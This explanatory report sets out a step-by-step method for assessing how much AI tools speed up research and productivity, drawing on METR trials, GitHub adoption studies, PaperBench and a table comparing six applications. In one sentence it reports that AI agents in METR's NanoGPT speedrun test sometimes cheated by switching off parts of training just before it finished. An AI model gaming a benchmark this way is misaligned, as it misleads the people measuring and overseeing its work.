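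Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work, and at 3, it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic counts the tasks that Claude "leads" using nearly the same definition as level 4.

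Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. An assessor should weight tasks by time or cost, because a simple count of automated tasks would give an hour of routine work the same weight as a month of planning. A list of what people do today can also mislead. It may include tasks that AI systems don't need, such as writing memos for one another, so automating those tasks might matter little. It may also leave out tasks that AI systems would do if they found new ways to do research.

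### Step 3: Measure AI's share and its cost advantage

Benjamin Jones proposes that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, should also measure AI's cost advantage over people at each task:

$$c = \frac{\text{correct results per dollar spent on AI}}{\text{correct results per dollar spent on people}}$$

AI's share of a field is then the share of tasks for which c is at least one. To find its overall advantage at those tasks, an assessor has to average the values of c. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, so a good result on one question makes up for a bad result on another. Research is less forgiving of mistakes, so Jones recommends an average that depends on θ, his measure of bottlenecks. When θ is −1, the average is:

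$$C = \left(\text{mean of } \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\right)^{-2}$$

If AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people at one task and equally cost-effective at another, the ordinary average of the two ratios is 50.5, but Jones's average is 3.3.

Jones suggests starting with the PaperBench benchmark, in which AI tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks and compares AI's success and speed with people's. The best AI model in the original 2025 test could do about 21% of the work. If that work took 21% of the budget and AI did it for free, replication would become at most 1.6 times as fast with θ at −1. Newer models should do better, but replicating a paper doesn't test whether AI can choose what to study.

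The main error in this step is leaving out the cost of failures and checking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) for about 3% of what people would cost. If that is the cost of one attempt, each success costs 6% of the human cost, because half the attempts fail. If someone also has to check every attempt, at 10% of the human cost, each success costs 26%. The cost advantage then falls from about 33-fold to about fourfold.

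### METR's comparison of human and AI costs

For problems where a better solution is always possible, METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent.

METR estimated the human work behind progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. By both estimates, each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

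The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

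These results describe AI working alone, whereas most researchers work with it. A team that spent its first $1,000 on an agent and the rest on people might do better than either would alone. METR also did not test newer models such as Opus 5. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished, so the comparison needs to include the cost of catching them.

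In an earlier note, METR (2026) says such contests are good evidence about AI research when the task resembles real research, many people have already worked on it, and agents compete under similar conditions. The NanoGPT contest has a long record of human attempts, but its model is far smaller than the models AI companies sell, and some improvements to small models don't help large ones.

### Step 4: Find the limiting step

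A stage limits the whole process if work piles up in front of it and extra people or money there would speed up the result. Waiting time at each stage is a usable measure, but adding resources to one stage at a time is a better test, because a long queue may have little effect if other work can continue in the meantime. The main error is to assume that the stage that limits the process today will always be the one that does.

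At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many. An assessor might have expected this to hold output down to what people could review. Instead, the company let AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
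|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't rule out defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain.

Demirer and colleagues found tighter limits across GitHub. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, based on how gains shrank between writing code and releasing it. This corresponds to a θ of about −3, a tighter bottleneck than the −1 that Jones uses. The company in He and colleagues' study may have avoided some of this bottleneck because it was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

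Researchers could use a benchmark to test these limits directly. On PaperBench, for example, they could give an AI system correct code for a random selection of papers and see how much more of each paper it replicated. A small improvement would mean that writing code wasn't what held it back.

### Step 5: Estimate spillovers to other fields

Citations are a usable measure of spillovers between fields, as in Liu and Ma's ranking of central fields. Growth models, such as the one by Davidson and colleagues, can then estimate how much an advance in one field eventually speeds up progress in the others.

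The main error is to mistake an application's influence for its effect on the pace of progress. Thousands of researchers can cite a tool without reaching useful results any sooner. Jones gives AlphaFold as an example of a radical gain at one important task that does little by itself to speed up drug design. An assessor should therefore also check whether outcomes have improved in the fields that cite the tool.

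Another danger is counting the same benefit as both a direct effect and a spillover. If the outcome in step 1 is new medicines, AlphaFold's help in designing a medicine is part of its direct effect, while its help in designing an enzyme that breaks down plastic is a spillover. If the outcome is progress in biology as a whole, both are part of the direct effect.

### Step 6: Allow for adoption

A tool speeds up only the work people use it for. The best measure is the share of work done with the tool, taken from usage records. The main error is to count everyone who has tried the tool as a full user.

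*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted them. That is fast adoption for tools that only became common in 2025. But a project with one AI-written change counts the same as a project in which AI writes nearly everything, and some use leaves no trace. If a fifth of projects became 1.5 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, total output would rise by only 10%.

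The benefits of adopting AI also take time to appear. In He and colleagues' study, developers produced about 1.5 times as much after three months with AI as they had before, and nearly twice as much after nine. An early measurement would therefore have underestimated the later effect. Gains also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Estimates from new projects may therefore overstate how much AI can help a bank or government with decades of old software.

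### Step 7: Compare with what would have happened anyway

Without a given tool, other inventors might soon have produced a similar one. An assessor can estimate how long that would have taken from the time independent rivals took to match the tool. The main error is to forget that rivals often learn from the leader, which makes this estimate too short. A second laboratory that matches a tool after one year by copying published methods might have needed three years without them.

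Suppose a technology improves by 5% a year, and a new AI tool raises this to 7% wherever people use it. If half of the field adopts it, the average pace is 6%. If a rival would have released an equally good tool three years later, the original tool leaves the technology about 3% better than it would otherwise have been. The tool's makers could truthfully say it adds two percentage points a year where people use it, but without it the field would have lost only about seven months of progress at the old pace.

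The same comparison matters for short-term effects. Output can rise after people adopt AI for other reasons, such as more staff, easier projects or a demanding new boss. Researchers can separate these causes from the effect of AI in several ways, each suited to a somewhat different question.

### What randomized trials can establish

A randomized trial can show that AI caused a change, at least for the people, tasks and tools in the trial. METR's first trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use early-2025 AI tools, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

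METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. The plausible ranges run from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

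METR now considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

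Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. But if developers leave half of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the measured saving is only 17%.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from keeping the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial, but more of them might refuse to join.

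Even a perfect trial of single tasks wouldn't show whether a company releases better software, because finishing a task sooner may only lengthen the queue for review. To measure the pace of progress, researchers would have to assign AI to whole teams and follow their projects to the end, which would be slow and expensive.

### What staggered adoption can establish

When people start using AI at different times, researchers can compare changes in each new user's output with changes among colleagues whose AI use stays the same. This method works for whole companies over long periods and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. He et al. used it to study 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

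The method assumes that, without AI, both groups' output would have changed in the same way. He and colleagues found no sign that adopters' output was rising faster before they adopted AI. But they can't rule out that some developers started using AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

The estimated effect also depends on the method of calculation. Output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but part of that increase happened across the whole company. After allowing for monthly company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Averaged over the months since adoption, the same approach gives an increase of 22%. Two methods designed for gradual adoption give 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

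The estimated cost of each extra pull request depends on how much of the increase is attributed to AI. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. If AI caused the whole increase, each extra pull request cost about $37. If AI caused a 1.46-fold increase, each cost about $61. Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing the pull requests.

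### What surveys and simulations can establish

Surveys are quick and can cover work that leaves no record, as well as situations that haven't happened. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show whether managers think researchers or computing power is scarcer.

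Surveys are much weaker evidence about the size of an effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 company executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Both surveys could be right, because AI may help some workers a lot without yet changing a whole firm. But METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

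Simulations calculate what would follow from a set of assumptions. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to economic growth. Users can change its assumptions and see how the forecast changes. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) points out that simulations can explore many possible economies and policies, while a study of one economy may not apply elsewhere.

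A simulation can show which assumptions matter most and whether a claim about explosive growth is consistent with them, but not whether the assumptions are true. GATE, one such simulation, models the economy as a whole, so it gives no estimate for a single tool such as AlphaFold. An assessor could use trials or staggered adoption to measure a tool's effect on one stage of research, then use a simulation to estimate the resulting effect on the whole economy.

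### Six applications compared

The table applies the procedure to six uses of AI, with steps 2 and 3 combined. "Measured" means someone recorded the result, "modelled" means it was calculated from assumed inputs, and "judged" means it is an informed opinion. Where a tool's developers or users measured the result, the table names them.

| Application and outcome | AI's tasks and cost advantage | Limiting step | Spillovers | Adoption | Without it |
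|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agent (AlphaZero and its successors): faster algorithms | A small share of algorithm research, mainly searching for methods (judged) | Finding problems that people can turn into games with clear scores (judged) | Helped AlphaProof prove theorems, but by an unknown amount (judged) | Sorting routines in a library with several million users (measured) | Some matrix methods up to about three years later (judged) |
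| Fast trading model: productivity of listed companies | Reacting to prices; AI's advantage over simpler programs unknown (judged) | Learning something new about companies (judged) | Harmful: ending the races would cut trading costs by 17% (modelled) | Six firms won 82% of races (measured) | A rival makes the trade 5 to 10 millionths of a second later (measured) |
| Protein-structure tool (AlphaFold): new treatments | A structure in seconds, when an experiment can cost $100,000 or more (measured) | Choosing targets and running clinical trials (judged) | 16% to 25% more papers on newly predicted proteins, relative to solved ones (measured) | Crystallographers' shortcut now almost as common for unfamiliar proteins as for familiar ones (measured) | A similar tool perhaps a few years later (judged) |
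| Chip-design tool (AlphaChip): computing power per dollar | Layout in hours instead of months (measured by Google) | Overall design and manufacturing; instant layout saves about 8% of a two-year project (modelled) | High: chip research has a weight of about 5, or perhaps 2.5 (modelled) | 25 blocks of one Google processor (measured by Google) | Possibly no delay, because commercial tools generally did better in an outside test (judged) |
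| Regulator's review assistant (Elsa): time until patients get effective drugs | Some tasks in six minutes instead of two to three days (measured by the FDA) | Clinical trials before the review (judged) | Small, though many drug companies could gain from faster decisions (judged) | More than 70% of FDA staff by the end of 2025 (measured by the FDA) | A similar assistant within months (judged) |
| Automated AI researcher (Claude): capability of new AI models | Led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 (measured by Anthropic) | Computing power for experiments, and human judgement (judged) | Potentially high: software research has a weight of about 1, with a range of 0.5 to 2 (modelled) | Does large parts of the task in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research (measured by Anthropic) | Anthropic improving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of twice (judged, from METR's estimates)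 |

One weak result can cancel several strong ones. Chip research has the largest spillovers in the table, but if commercial software can lay out chips just as well, AlphaChip hardly changes the pace. AlphaFold's effects are the best measured, but the measurements mostly cover biological research rather than treatments. The automated AI researcher has no obviously weak result, but most of the evidence on its limits and spillovers comes from models or judgement.

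An assessor should repeat the estimate with the lowest and highest plausible values for each uncertain input. For example, if rivals would have matched AlphaFold after one year instead of five, its effect would be about a fifth as large. Fast trading would have little effect on technological progress under any plausible values. The estimate for automated AI research depends heavily on whether better AI can make up for a shortage of computing power, so an experiment to test that would be more useful than another count of the code that AI writes.
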